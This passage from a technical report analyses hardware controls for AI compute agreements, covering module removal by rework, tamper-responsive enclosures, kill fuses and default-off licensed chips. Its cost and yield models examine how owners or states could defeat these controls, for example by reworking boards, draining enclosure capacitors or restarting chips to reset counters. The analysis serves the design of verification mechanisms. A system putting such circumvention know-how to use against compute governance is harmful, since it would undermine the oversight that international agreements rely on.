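That owner may also need new memory stacks, especially if the module is in the original ones, and the new stacks would have to be of a type that the die accepts. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, or about eight for each. At that rate, rebuilding 100,000 accelerators would take 800,000 stacks, which is 40 per cent of the roughly 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese manufacturer CXMT to make in 2026.

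*Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) models the final assembly of a new package with several compute dies and memory stacks. Its figures imply a yield of 88.6 per cent for the basic design and 78.6 per cent for one with twice as many parts. No source gives a yield for rebuilding a package, but an owner would have to repeat this assembly with used parts and would be unlikely to do better. The owner would also lose some dies while taking the old package apart.

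*Chiplet Actuary* (2022), a cost model for packages made of several chips, shows why the number of parts matters. If each part bonds successfully with probability b, and the interposer bonds to the base with probability s, a package with n parts works with probability bⁿs. A single bad joint can waste every good chip in the package. For a rebuilt package, the formula needs one more term, r, for the share of dies that survive removal:

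y = r × bⁿ × s

Suppose a die and six memory stacks each bond successfully 98 per cent of the time and the interposer 95 per cent of the time. The assembly yield is then about 82 per cent, between the two estimates for new packages. If 60 per cent of the dies survive removal, the overall yield is about 50 per cent.

A designer could try to lower r by choosing a stronger bond, such as hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two chips directly, without solder. *Reworkable Die to Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes*, a paper from Adeia, which licenses the technology, explains that the bond starts weak and strengthens with time and heat, so manufacturers can remove a faulty die only before the bond becomes permanent. A factory could therefore correct its own mistakes and still sell a package that is very hard to take apart. Memory will not provide this protection soon, because the next generation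 of stacks will keep its microbumps, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. A module bonded directly to the accelerator die would be harder to separate, but the manufacturer would have to change the die to give it a suitable bonding surface.

A module inside the package is also of little use for accelerators that already exist. Inspectors would have to take the package apart and rebuild it to install the module, and they would destroy about as many chips as an owner trying to remove it.

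### What the owner keeps

A simple model shows when the work is worth its cost. Let V be the value of a working accelerator to its owner, c the cost of reworking one chip, and y the share of chips that work afterwards. The owner pays c for every chip and keeps yV on average. Designing and testing the new hardware adds a fixed cost F, spread over a fleet of N chips:

gain per chip = yV − c − F/N

The formula assumes that a chip is worthless with its module attached, as it would be once licences had stopped. Rework pays if the yield is higher than the break-even yield:

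y\* = (c + F/N) / V

A reasonable round number for V is $30,000. In 2025, Chinese traders and industry sources told Reuters that a server with eight of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips would cost more than 1 million yuan and one with eight B200s more than 3 million, or at least $17,000 and $52,000 per chip. The other figures in the table are also assumed. The board-level cost includes $3,000 for labour, a little more than the highest Shenzhen repair price, and $2,000 for a new board.

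| What the owner rebuilds | F | c | y | Gain per chip, 10 chips | Gain per chip, 10,000 chips | Fleet needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card or tray | $50,000 | $1,500 | 0.99 | $23,200 | $28,195 | 2 |
| Board | $2 million | $5,000 | 0.90 | −$178,000 | $21,800 | 91 |
| Package | $100 million | $10,000 | 0.50 | −$9,995,000 | −$5,000 | 20,000 |

With 10,000 chips, rebuilding the boards leaves the owner $218 million better off, while rebuilding the packages loses $50 million. With 10 chips, designing a new board isn't worth the fixed cost, but the owner could pay a repair shop to use second-hand boards. That would remove almost all of the fixed cost and leave a gain of about $22,000 per chip, so small size alone does not protect a fleet from rework.

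Package-level integration deters an owner only if it pushes the yield below y\*. For 10,000 chips, y\* is 67 per cent, so the stipulated yield of 50 per cent is low enough. For the 100,000 accelerators in the opening example, the fixed cost is only $1,000 per chip and y\* falls to 37 per cent. A 50 per cent yield then leaves a gain of $4,000 per chip, or $400 million in total. To prevent this, more than 55 per cent of the dies would have to break during removal. Even for a very large fleet, y\* never falls below c/V, which is one third here.

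These thresholds depend heavily on V. A government that cannot buy new accelerators may value each one far above its market price. If V is $90,000, the break-even yield for 100,000 chips is 12 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the dies would have to break. Age may not lower V much. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that the price of five-year-old A100 servers has tripled, to as much as $82,000.

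Delay reduces the gain from rework. If rework keeps a chip idle for one of its three remaining useful years, V falls from $30,000 to $20,000. Rebuilding the boards of 10,000 chips would still gain $12,800 per chip, but rebuilding the packages of 100,000 chips would lose $1,000 per chip.

An owner who stays in the agreement has more to lose, because the chips can still do permitted work. If that work is worth L per chip, rework pays only when yV − c − F/N exceeds L. Suppose the module blocks only large training runs and a chip keeps $20,000 of its value. Rebuilding the boards of 10,000 chips then gains $1,800 per chip, which a small risk of being caught would outweigh. If the owner leaves the agreement and the licences stop, L falls to zero and the gain returns to $21,800.

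The other parties to an agreement may care less about the owner's profit than about how many chips the owner frees. If they want to keep that number below 10,000, the threshold in Petrie's proposal, the yield for a fleet of 100,000 chips must stay below 10 per cent. For that to happen, about 88 per cent of the dies would have to break during removal. For a fleet of a million, the yield would have to stay below 1 per cent.

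### Against a firm and against a state

For a firm, a module on a card or tray is no physical barrier, because its own technicians could remove it. Only legal penalties and the risk of being noticed would deter the firm. A module on the accelerator's board is a modest barrier. The firm would have to hire or build a workshop, involve more people, and explain why chips had left the data centre. At 500 chips a month, one Shenzhen company would need 20 months to process 10,000 accelerators. A module in the package is a strong barrier, because the firm would need custom interposers, new memory and time in a packaging plant, which it could hardly obtain in secret.

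A state that has left the agreement can work openly. It could remove modules from cards and trays in days or weeks. How fast it could rebuild boards would depend on the number of production lines. A factory converting 4,000 chips a month would need 25 months to convert 100,000, but ten such factories would need two and a half. This assumes that H100-class packages are as easy to move as gaming processors, which nobody has shown. Even if the work took ten factories three times as long, the state would have most of its computing power back within a year.

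A module in the package would delay a state for longer, but the state could shorten the delay by preparing. While still in the agreement, it could design the interposer and practise on a few hundred chips, paying most of the fixed cost before inspectors had any reason to look at the fleet. It would also need its own packaging industry. Patel and colleagues report that the Chinese packaging companies JCET and Tongfu are building capacity for stacking high-bandwidth memory, which requires some of the same skills. A state without such companies might need years to rebuild its first package, and by then many of the accelerators would be out of date.

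## Enclosures that reveal removal or destroy the chip

The estimates for reworking boards and packages assumed that the owner had to deal only with solder, glue and fragile parts. Designers could make removal harder by sealing the accelerator and its module together in an enclosure that ruins the accelerator when someone opens it. If the enclosure worked reliably, an external module could gate a chip with unmodified silicon, because the owner could no longer move a working die to another board.

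*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes tamper-responsive enclosures as tamper-evident ones "with enforcement built in" and rates them as moderately feasible within one to five years. A purely tamper-evident enclosure is easier to build, but it leaves the chip working, so it deters removal only if someone checks the enclosure and the owner cares about the result.

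### From a broken mesh to a dead chip

A tamper-responsive enclosure first has to detect an intrusion. Usually, a fine conductive track winds back and forth through the walls, with its passes so close together that a tool cannot get through without disturbing it. A circuit inside continuously measures the track's resistance or its capacitance (how much charge it stores at a given voltage), and a break in the track changes the reading. Petrie and colleagues propose adding sensors for radiation, laser light, temperature and disturbances in the supply voltage, to catch attacks that leave the track intact.

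Radio waves can also reveal an intrusion. In the design in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), antennas inside a metal case measure how radio waves travel and reflect, and a foreign object changes the pattern. A few antennas can cover a large system with a complicated shape, which would suit a server tray, but Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype's detection tests used only metal probes. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, 2025) lists signal manipulation by an attacker, background noise and legal limits on the wide radio band as further weaknesses. It adds a surface whose reflections the system can alter electronically, and its experiments showed that this could make detection more secure, sensitive and robust.

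The sensors must also work while the accelerator is unplugged, in storage or on a lorry, so the enclosure needs a battery. A battery outside the enclosure is easier to replace, but the owner can disconnect it. Petrie and colleagues therefore treat a loss of battery power as tampering. The enclosure stays armed for its whole life and destroys the accelerator if the battery runs flat.

The circuit compares each reading with the expected value and triggers the response when the difference passes a threshold. Petrie and colleagues suggest a network of sensors, any of which can set off the response on its own, so that an attacker cannot disarm the enclosure by disabling one part. The response must finish before the attacker can interrupt it. According to Petrie and Aarne, active sensing can react within about a millisecond.

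### Why erasing keys is not enough

Most experience with such enclosures comes from hardware security modules, small computers that store cryptographic keys and use them on request without releasing them. According to *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022), these devices need a physical boundary that detects tampering and triggers the erasure of all their critical secrets.

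Erasing a device's keys when someone opens its enclosure works when the attacker wants the keys. Someone who opens an accelerator's enclosure to remove the module wants the accelerator's arithmetic, which an unmodified die performs without any secret. Erasing the module's keys would permanently stop it from granting permission, but the owner was going to discard the module anyway. The cloud security controller's reset had the same weakness.

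Losing power also affects the two devices differently. A security module can keep its keys in memory that needs constant power, so the keys disappear if the battery fails or someone cuts a wire. An accelerator that loses power only switches off. To destroy it, the enclosure needs stored energy and a way to deliver it to the right part of the chip while someone is trying to prevent this. The long record of hardware security modules is therefore good evidence that an enclosure can detect an intrusion, but weak evidence that it can destroy an accelerator in time.

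### Destroying the chip from outside

Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable an accelerator permanently. Only one of them, antifuses inside the die, requires a change to the silicon.

The simpler of these uses large capacitors, which store charge while the accelerator runs. When the sensors detect tampering, the capacitors release it as a voltage that critical parts of the chip cannot withstand. Petrie and Aarne consider this a good option for existing accelerators because it needs only modest additions to the circuit around the die. But capacitors slowly lose their charge, so the battery must keep them charged while the accelerator is off, or the enclosure must discharge them into the chip before they run down. The wires that carry the surge also lie outside the die, so the enclosure has to protect them as well as the chip.

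The other method puts a reactive material on the chip's surface. Petrie and Aarne give the example of nanothermite. A small electrical pulse can ignite it, producing enough local heat to destroy the components beneath. Petrie and colleagues would add it during packaging, so the accelerator's designer would not have to change the circuits. They also note that a burnt chip is clearly inoperable and hard to reverse-engineer. The material could complicate manufacturing, and a poor design could be dangerous. Petrie and Aarne call the approach experimental and report no test results for either method.

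*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 talk at the security conference BSides Las Vegas, describes eight tests of a cruder method, which sets off small explosive charges on graphics processors. The test chip was Nvidia's P100, an older data-centre accelerator. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or with no clear damage. The speaker concludes that a properly placed charge is effective and suitable for immediate deployment.

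The tests show that a device outside an unmodified die can destroy it. But they covered only the destructive response, not a complete enclosure with its own sensors, and the talk leaves combining it with advanced tamper detection to future work. A partial failure also matters more for a gate than for protecting secrets, because a chip that comes loose in one piece might work on another board.

Explosives also bring practical problems. According to the talk, these include permits, trained staff, transport rules, disposal, and containment that would still need certification. An agreement covering 100,000 accelerators would put 100,000 explosive charges in working data centres, next to technicians and inspectors. States might accept that for a few military devices, but commercial operators seem very unlikely to.

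### Keys derived from the enclosure

An enclosure can also work without stored energy by using its own structure as the source of a key. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between electrodes, and these vary from mesh to mesh. A circuit measures them when the device starts and computes a key from them. Engineers call such a source a physical unclonable function, or PUF. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* describes a design in which this key decrypts the device's other secrets. Damaging the mesh changes its capacitance, so the circuit can no longer compute the right key.

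The enclosure doesn't need a battery, since nothing has to happen at the moment of attack. But temperature and age also change the capacitance slightly, so the circuit must correct small errors in its measurements. The key may be lost on a warm day if the circuit corrects too little, or survive a careful intrusion if it corrects too much. Petrie and Aarne add that computing the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors. When the device uses the key, an attacker with the right laboratory equipment might read it from the wires and registers it passes through.

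A security module only has to erase its key when someone tampers with it. In a gate, the key must also unlock something the accelerator cannot run without, such as its firmware. The objection is that one leaked copy frees every chip, and the cost of obtaining that copy doesn't grow with the number of accelerators. A state that spent $50 million on espionage or bribes to free 100,000 chips would pay $500 per chip, well below the assumed cost of moving a package to a new board.

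Encrypting settings that differ from chip to chip would avoid a secret shared by all chips. However, Petrie and Aarne note that the scheme works only against an owner who lacks the manufacturer's procedure for finding those settings. An owner who obtained the procedure could retune each accelerator.

### Getting the heat out

Hardware security modules give off little heat compared with accelerators. The H100's 700 watts of heat must pass through or around the enclosure, and Petrie and Aarne put Nvidia's newer B200 at up to 1,200 watts.

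Petrie and colleagues work through the case of a solid copper enclosure that touches the chip directly. If heat flows straight through a layer, the difference in temperature between its two sides is

ΔT = P × L / (A × k)

where P is the power, L the thickness of the layer, A the area of the die and k the material's thermal conductivity. For 700 watts, 2 centimetres of copper and a die of 820 square millimetres, the difference is about 42 °C. With the outside at 20 °C, the die would reach 62 °C, which an accelerator can tolerate.

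But a mesh that detects intrusion needs insulation between its tracks as well as copper, and insulators usually conduct heat badly. The table applies the same formula to two thin layers with assumed conductivities.

| Layer between die and cooler | Thickness | Conductivity (W per metre per °C) | Temperature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, as in the worked example | 20 mm | 401 | 42 °C |
| Heat-conducting filler | 0.1 mm | 5 | 17 °C |
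| Ordinary polymer | 0.1 mm | 0.3 | 285 °C |

A tenth of a millimetre of ordinary polymer would overheat the chip even without tampering, which is why Petrie and Aarne say that a boundary between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well. The filler would be acceptable, but a sensor made from it would have to detect intrusions as well as a conventional mesh does.

The alternative is a larger enclosure that contains the cooler too. For air cooling, the walls need openings, which Petrie and Aarne suggest filling with metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool. Radio sensing could check that nobody has altered the foam. For liquid cooling, pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. Petrie and colleagues expect that some such design will work, but call for thermal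 calculations for specific cases. Heat therefore doesn't rule out an enclosure for accelerators, but designers cannot simply enlarge a security module's enclosure.

The accelerator's data links similarly complicate the enclosure because they need many fast, delicate connections, each of which must cross the protected boundary without giving an attacker a way in.

### Repairs

An enclosure that destroys its contents when opened also prevents anyone from repairing them, and large clusters need frequent attention. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training run for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which used about 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or eight to nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions.

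If all 466 interruptions had been unexpected, hardware would have caused about 363 of them, or at most 15 a year for every 100 accelerators. Many hardware faults are in cables, switches or other parts that a technician could reach without opening an accelerator's enclosure, and a restart clears others, so fewer faults require opening one, though it isn't possible to tell how many fewer from this run.

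The effect depends on how much each enclosure contains. Petrie and colleagues favour one accelerator per enclosure, because operators can then replace a faulty unit much as they do now. But operators can no longer repair the unit, and someone has to account for every unit that leaves the building, because an owner planning to cheat could report working accelerators as broken and take them to a laboratory.

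A rack of 72 accelerators in one enclosure would have up to 11 hardware faults a year. If one fault in ten required a replacement part, the rack would lose about one accelerator a year, and its operator could install a few spares and never open the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne propose such spares and consider them easier to use in the NVL72, which has central switches, than with Google's chips. Those chips pass data across a grid, where one failed chip disrupts the routes. But if half the faults required a replacement part, the rack would lose five or six accelerators a year, and spares would soon become expensive.

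### False alarms

A false alarm in a destructive enclosure destroys an accelerator, whereas one in a security module erases a set of keys, which a well-run organisation can restore from a backup. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but then a careful intrusion is more likely to succeed.

Suppose a sensor takes a reading every millisecond, or about 3 × 10¹⁰ readings a year, and the operator accepts one false alarm a year per 1,000 accelerators. The chance of a false alarm must then be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per reading. If the readings vary randomly in a normal distribution, the alarm threshold must be about 7.5 standard deviations from the average, and an intrusion that shifts the reading by less than this may go unnoticed. Designers could lower the threshold by waiting for several unusual readings in a row, but the sensor would then respond more slowly. Real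 disturbances are also less regular than random noise. Petrie and colleagues warn that an accelerator's high temperatures may change the sensors' calibration, and a chip heats up or cools down whenever its workload changes.

Occasional false alarms would be affordable. If they destroyed one in 1,000 accelerators a year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 chips annually, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Even at 1 per cent a year, the fleet would lose about 3 per cent of its chips over three years. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would regard an extra cost of 1 to 2 per cent as significant in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required the scheme, and 20 per cent if leaders strongly supported it.

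Many enclosures firing together would be much worse. A long power cut, a flood or a faulty batch of batteries could destroy thousands of accelerators at once, and so could an enemy who found a way to set off the sensors. Petrie and colleagues therefore require that nobody be able to trigger the response maliciously at scale. A government asked to install these enclosures would want proof of this, because a rival could otherwise destroy its AI industry. For the same reason, it might prefer sensors with a high threshold, which are the easiest to get past.

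### Security against a state

The main public benchmark for enclosures is FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. Its highest rating is level 4. As of April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. They do mention that researchers had broken an older IBM device, the 4758. Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University extracted a key from it in 2001 by exploiting commands that its software accepted, without opening the enclosure. This doesn't show that attackers can open a level 4 enclosure, but a gate could fail in the same way if a flaw made its module grant permission to anyone.

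The clean record is only limited evidence that the enclosures are secure. Manufacturers publish little about how they work, and Petrie and Aarne think this is probably because hardware security often depends on secrecy and favours the attacker more than cryptography does. Few outsiders can have tested the designs thoroughly, and an agency that had defeated one would have good reason to keep quiet. The secrecy is also a problem for an AI agreement, since each government would want to examine the enclosures before allowing them near its accelerators. Level 4 certification concerns the protection of keys, so it is not evidence that an enclosure can destroy a 700-watt chip in time.

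Experts have become more cautious about how well enclosures can resist states. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, but found the cost per device hard to estimate. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved research problems, and expect states to be able to get around monitoring devices outside the chip until there is substantial progress on those problems.

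A state could destroy 1,000 of its 100,000 accelerators, at a cost of $30 million, while learning how the enclosure works. Every enclosure of a given model has the same weaknesses, so a method that works on one will probably work on many. If the state's engineers could then open half of the remaining enclosures without setting them off, it would have 49,500 working chips. To keep that number below the 10,000-chip threshold used for rework, the enclosures would have to destroy about 90 per cent of the remaining accelerators, even with experienced engineers opening them.

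The time needed to open each enclosure could still protect the agreement. If a specialist team needed two days per enclosure, 100 teams would take about five and a half years to open 100,000 enclosures holding one accelerator each, by which time most of the accelerators would be obsolete. If each enclosure held a rack of 72 accelerators, there would be only about 1,400 to open, and the same teams would finish in four weeks. Large enclosures are quicker to deploy and easier to cool, but opening one gives an attacker many chips. A destructive enclosure is therefore most useful when it holds a single accelerator, but heat and limited space make that design the hardest to build.

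### Seals, cameras and inspectors

Petrie and Aarne's development plan starts with a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that adapting existing methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years and that the enclosure could be in use within one to three years. They would leave enclosures meant to withstand an openly hostile state to a separate project, perhaps one run by governments with access to classified research.

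Nuclear inspections already use these methods. Inspectors fit the enclosures with seals that nobody can remove without leaving a mark, and cameras record everyone who approaches. Data centres usually have such cameras already. The seals must be where inspectors can see them. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a guide to the company's security modules, describes a small device covered in epoxy resin that would show signs of tampering. The device sits inside a sealed case where an inspector can't see it, so the inspector has to rely on the seal outside.

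Seals don't have to be perfect. Petrie and Aarne report that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War designs, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Suppose an owner tampers with m of its N accelerators. Inspectors examine n chosen at random, and have a chance d of noticing each broken seal they examine. The chance that they find at least one is approximately

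P = 1 − (1 − d × m/N)ⁿ

If the owner has freed 10,000 of 100,000 accelerators and inspectors notice half of the broken seals, checking 50 accelerators gives a 92 per cent chance of discovery. If the seals reveal tampering only one time in ten, inspectors would need to check about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. These figures assume that each seal is an independent test. If the owner had learned to replace seals perfectly, checking more of them would not help, which is a reason to combine seals with cameras and other evidence.

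Small violations are much harder to find. If the owner has opened only 300 accelerators, the same 50 checks with the better seals have a 7 per cent chance of detecting the violation. Three hundred chips are too few for a large training run, so the parties to a treaty on frontier AI might accept this low chance of detection. But 300 chips are enough for a state to practise removing the modules before it leaves the agreement.

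Keys derived from the enclosure are better suited to this task than to gating. An enclosure that has lost its key can no longer sign certificates, so the other side could discover the damage remotely. The accelerator inside would still work, but the owner could no longer prove that it was intact. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that each device frequently send a signal that all is well, and that someone investigate any device that stops sending it.

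People can also supply evidence. Three of the six verification layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These layers need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are.

Koopmanschap and Barten base their whole control regime on inspection. Every chip would be in a monitored facility, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared workloads would show what the chips were doing. If inspectors were still unsure about some hardware, the operator would switch it off and inspectors would verify that it stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to prevent violations in monitored facilities. It can do so without a gate on the chip,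 because inspectors would notice a violation early and the owner would have to stop or face the consequences.

All of this depends on the owner still admitting inspectors and fearing what they might report. An owner that has openly left the agreement does neither. A destructive enclosure might at least make such an owner lose some accelerators or some months of work. Breaking a seal doesn't damage the accelerators, and the owner can begin removing the modules at once.

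## The kill fuse: why a command to stop is not enough

An enclosure has to destroy the accelerator from outside, through wires that an intruder may cut first. A manufacturer willing to change the silicon could instead build the means of disabling the chip into the die. The simplest way is to add a kill fuse, a one-time bit that permanently disables the chip once set. Moving the die to another board does not remove the fuse.

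Whether the fuse makes an external module binding depends on what sets the fuse. The die could set it when the module sends a kill command, or when a regular signal from the module stops. A manufacturer could also make every chip locked and use a fuse to let someone enable it once.

### Kill commands

In the simplest design, the module sends the die a kill command when the owner breaks the rules, and the die sets its fuse. In the formal argument, the command is an input x that changes the die's state s, and no later input can change it back, so a new board is useless to the owner.

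But an owner who has already removed the module is safe, because a board without a module never sends the command. The fuse stays unset, so the die works like an unmodified one. The same is true of a chip diverted before it had a module.

The owner also chooses when to disconnect the modules. A government that plans to leave an agreement could disconnect them the night before it announces its withdrawal. To stop the chips before then, the other side would have to send the command while the government was still a member, on evidence that might turn out to be wrong.

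Signing the command would stop a vandal from killing chips with a forged one, but the owner could still block a real one. The die would then receive nothing, just as if nobody had sent a command, so it could not detect the blocking.

Sending the command by another route, such as a radio receiver on the die, has the same problem. Petrie points out that no "off" signal can reliably reach chips that are in unknown locations, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet. A kill command is therefore useful mainly against an owner who doesn't expect it.

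### Chips that someone enables once

Shipping chips locked from the factory protects against diversion. Inspectors enable a chip only after fitting the module, so a chip stolen before then doesn't work.

Chip designers already use a related technique, logic locking, in which a circuit computes correctly only with the right key. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on logic locking, discusses antifuses as one place to store the key. An antifuse can be an ordinary transistor with a thin layer of oxide that a high voltage breaks through. The paper notes that antifuses are hard to find with an electron microscope, but that someone who finds one can probe the bit it stores. A key shared by every chip of a model would be at risk as soon as a well-equipped laboratory obtained one of the chips.

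The fuse that enables the chip also needs protection. If a high voltage were enough to set it, a thief could apply one. The die would have to check a code before setting the fuse, and each chip would need a different code.

Even if all this works, the control ends once inspectors enable the chip. The die then runs on any board, and the owner can remove the module as easily as from an unmodified accelerator. The design could stop a smuggler but not the government in the opening example, because inspectors had already enabled its hundred thousand accelerators.

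### Fuses that respond to a lost signal

Removing the module has a consequence only if the die responds when the module's signal stops. The module could send a signal at regular intervals, and the die could count its clock cycles since the last one and set the fuse when the count passes a limit. The die would also need enough energy to set the fuse.

To detect the loss, the die needs a signal that a replacement board cannot imitate. The signal must therefore depend on a key, and the die must be able to check the signal.

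The energy is a problem because an antifuse needs a higher voltage than the chip's logic uses. A charge pump, a small circuit that raises the supply voltage in steps, can produce that voltage on the die. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) describes a pump in a 65-nanometre process that takes up about 12,200 square micrometres and can serve many bits, each of about 4 square micrometres. A million such bits and a pump would fill about 4 square millimetres, or half a per cent of a die the size of the H100's. Those cells generate keys rather than disable circuits, but the comparison suggests that area is not the main obstacle.

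Supplying the high voltage from outside the die would save the pump's area, but would also let the owner withhold that voltage. Petrie cautions that writing to antifuses depends on a high-voltage source outside the circuit that uses them, which an attacker may be able to disable. He makes an exception for bits that the manufacturer writes in a trusted facility. A fuse is therefore safe for information written before the owner receives the chip, but much less reliable if the die has to write to it while the owner is trying to prevent that.

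A charge pump on the die is harder to disable, but it stores no energy. While the chip is running, a board that supplies it with 700 watts can also power the pump. But an owner who wants to remove the module will switch off the power first, and without power the die can't count cycles or set a fuse.

Whether the limit still works when the owner switches the die on again, on a new board, depends on where the count starts. If it starts from zero and the limit is one hour, the owner can keep using the chip by restarting it every 59 minutes. Training runs save their progress regularly, so the restarts would waste some time but would not prevent the work.

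Designers can close this gap by storing enough energy to set the fuse when the power fails. But chips also lose power during normal handling. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that chips cannot answer cryptographic challenges during shipping and warehousing, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests supplying power continuously, even in transit. If the manufacturer arms the fuse at the factory, a battery that runs out in transit destroys the accelerator. Inspectors could arm the fuse on arrival instead, but then anyone who diverts the chip on the way gets a working one.

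### Thousands of fuses in the arithmetic circuits

Someone with a focused ion beam machine could defeat a single fuse by cutting the wire that connects it to the rest of the chip. The die would then go on working even after the fuse was set. The interim flexHEG report by Petrie and colleagues therefore proposes thousands or even millions of one-time bits throughout the accelerator. Setting a bit would disable the component it belongs to, such as a multiplication circuit. When the enclosure detected tampering or lost power, nearby capacitors would provide the energy to set the bits.

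Petrie and colleagues favour antifuses because they are relatively simple to make and an attacker cannot reset them by depositing electrons. Placing antifuses far from the chip's surface would protect them further. Petrie and colleagues expect standard manufacturing processes to be sufficient, though someone still has to design the circuits. Petrie and Aarne call the approach highly effective, but it has to be deeply integrated during chip design, so it cannot help with existing accelerators.

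The proposal works only if nobody can reset the bits on a large scale. Petrie and colleagues are not sure of this, and ask whether an automated focused ion beam could repair antifuses quickly. The repair time depends heavily on the number of bits. If a machine could repair one bit per second, a chip with a thousand bits would take 17 minutes, and one machine could restore 10,000 chips in about four months. With a million bits, each chip would take nearly 12 days, and 10,000 chips would take one machine more than 300 years.

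More bits also need more charge. As a rough illustration, suppose each antifuse draws one milliampere for a tenth of a millisecond, and the capacitors fall from 10 volts to 5 as they discharge. A thousand bits then need 20 microfarads, which a tiny component can provide. A million bits need 20,000 microfarads, and setting them takes 10 milliseconds if the circuit can deliver 10 amperes. That gives an intruder more time to interrupt the process, although the chip may become useless well before the last bit is set.

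All the bits, however many there are, share an energy source outside the die. An owner who gets past the enclosure's sensors and drains the capacitors can remove the die with every fuse unset and run it on an ordinary board. The fuses make the destruction more thorough and harder to repair than an external voltage surge would, but they still depend on the enclosure to trigger them, so this gate isn't binding by the strict test. Petrie and colleagues also leave open which type of one-time memory to use, how to design the distributed circuit, and whether another self-destruct mechanism would be better.

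The table compares the three basic designs, including what a saboteur could do with each.

| Design | The owner removes the module | The chip loses power | Malicious triggering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die sets a fuse on a kill command | The chip keeps working | The die cannot set the fuse, and works again when power returns | A thief with the signing key could destroy every chip that receives the command |
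| The die sets a fuse when the module's signal stops | The fuse disables the chip, if the die notices the loss and has the energy to act | Without stored energy, the chip survives; with it, an ordinary power cut may destroy the chip | Blocking the signal, or cutting the power, could destroy a fleet |
| A fuse enables a locked chip once | The chip keeps working | The chip stays enabled | Nobody can disable an enabled chip, but a saboteur could delay new ones |

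### Why a binding chip must be default-off

The kill command fails on any default-on chip, which runs unless it receives a stop message, because the chip will run on an ordinary board that never sends one. Stronger signatures, more fuses or a better radio receiver change only what happens when a stop message arrives. A binding chip must therefore be default-off, staying idle unless it has permission to run.

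A chip with a lost-signal fuse can be either default-on or default-off. If the die can work for an hour after every restart before it needs a signal, the chip is default-on for that hour, and the owner can get another hour by restarting it, indefinitely. If the die needs a valid signal before it does any work, the chip is default-off, and the fuse is no longer essential because a die without permission is already idle.

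Petrie calls his off-switch a "deadman's switch", after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. Each security circuit on the die stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence adds a fixed amount, and each operation subtracts one. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit halts the part of the chip it controls.

If a licence permits 1,000 operations and the owner cuts the power after 600, the die loses the remaining 400 and restarts with zero operations left. Cutting the power would keep a kill fuse from blowing, but here the owner only loses some permitted work. The die doesn't have to detect that anyone has removed the module, and it needs no stored energy or high voltage to stop.

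A chip must be off by default, but that is not enough. Its permission to run must also expire, or enabling the chip once would leave it on permanently. The permission must also be impossible to forge or reuse, or the owner could supply it from a replacement board.

The part that withholds permission must also be in the die. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd et al., 2026) describes a system that lets an accelerator run only in approved places. The chip answers timed challenges over a 5G radio link, and each answer that arrives in time earns a short lease. If the link is cut, the challenges stop, the lease runs out on a timer and the chip halts, so the complete package is default-off. But the radio and the circuit that enforces the lease are separate parts next to the die, and the design assumes that the owner cannot tamper with the package. If the die itself can run without a lease, an owner could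 mount it in a new package without those parts.

### Temporary and permanent refusal

A default-off chip can refuse to run until it receives a licence, or it can disable itself permanently. Rajaraman and colleagues compared the two in a replay of simulated radio exchanges. They set the time limit so that about one honest answer in 1,000 would arrive too late, and applied it to 20 honest chips for 1,000 rounds each. A rule that permanently disabled a chip after one late answer shut down 11 of the 20 chips, compared with 9 on an ordinary 5G network. With temporary licences, no honest chip stopped for more than one round.

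The result is close to what chance predicts. An honest chip with a one-in-1,000 chance of failure per round has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 rounds, so about 13 of 20 would fail. Twenty simulated runs are too few to establish a false-alarm rate for real use, as Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge, but the problem isn't specific to radio. With one check a day for five years and the same error rate, permanent refusal would destroy about 84 per cent of honest chips. With temporary refusal, each chip would lose about two days of work on average. To keep permanent losses to 1 per cent, designers would need fewer than one false refusal in 180,000 checks.

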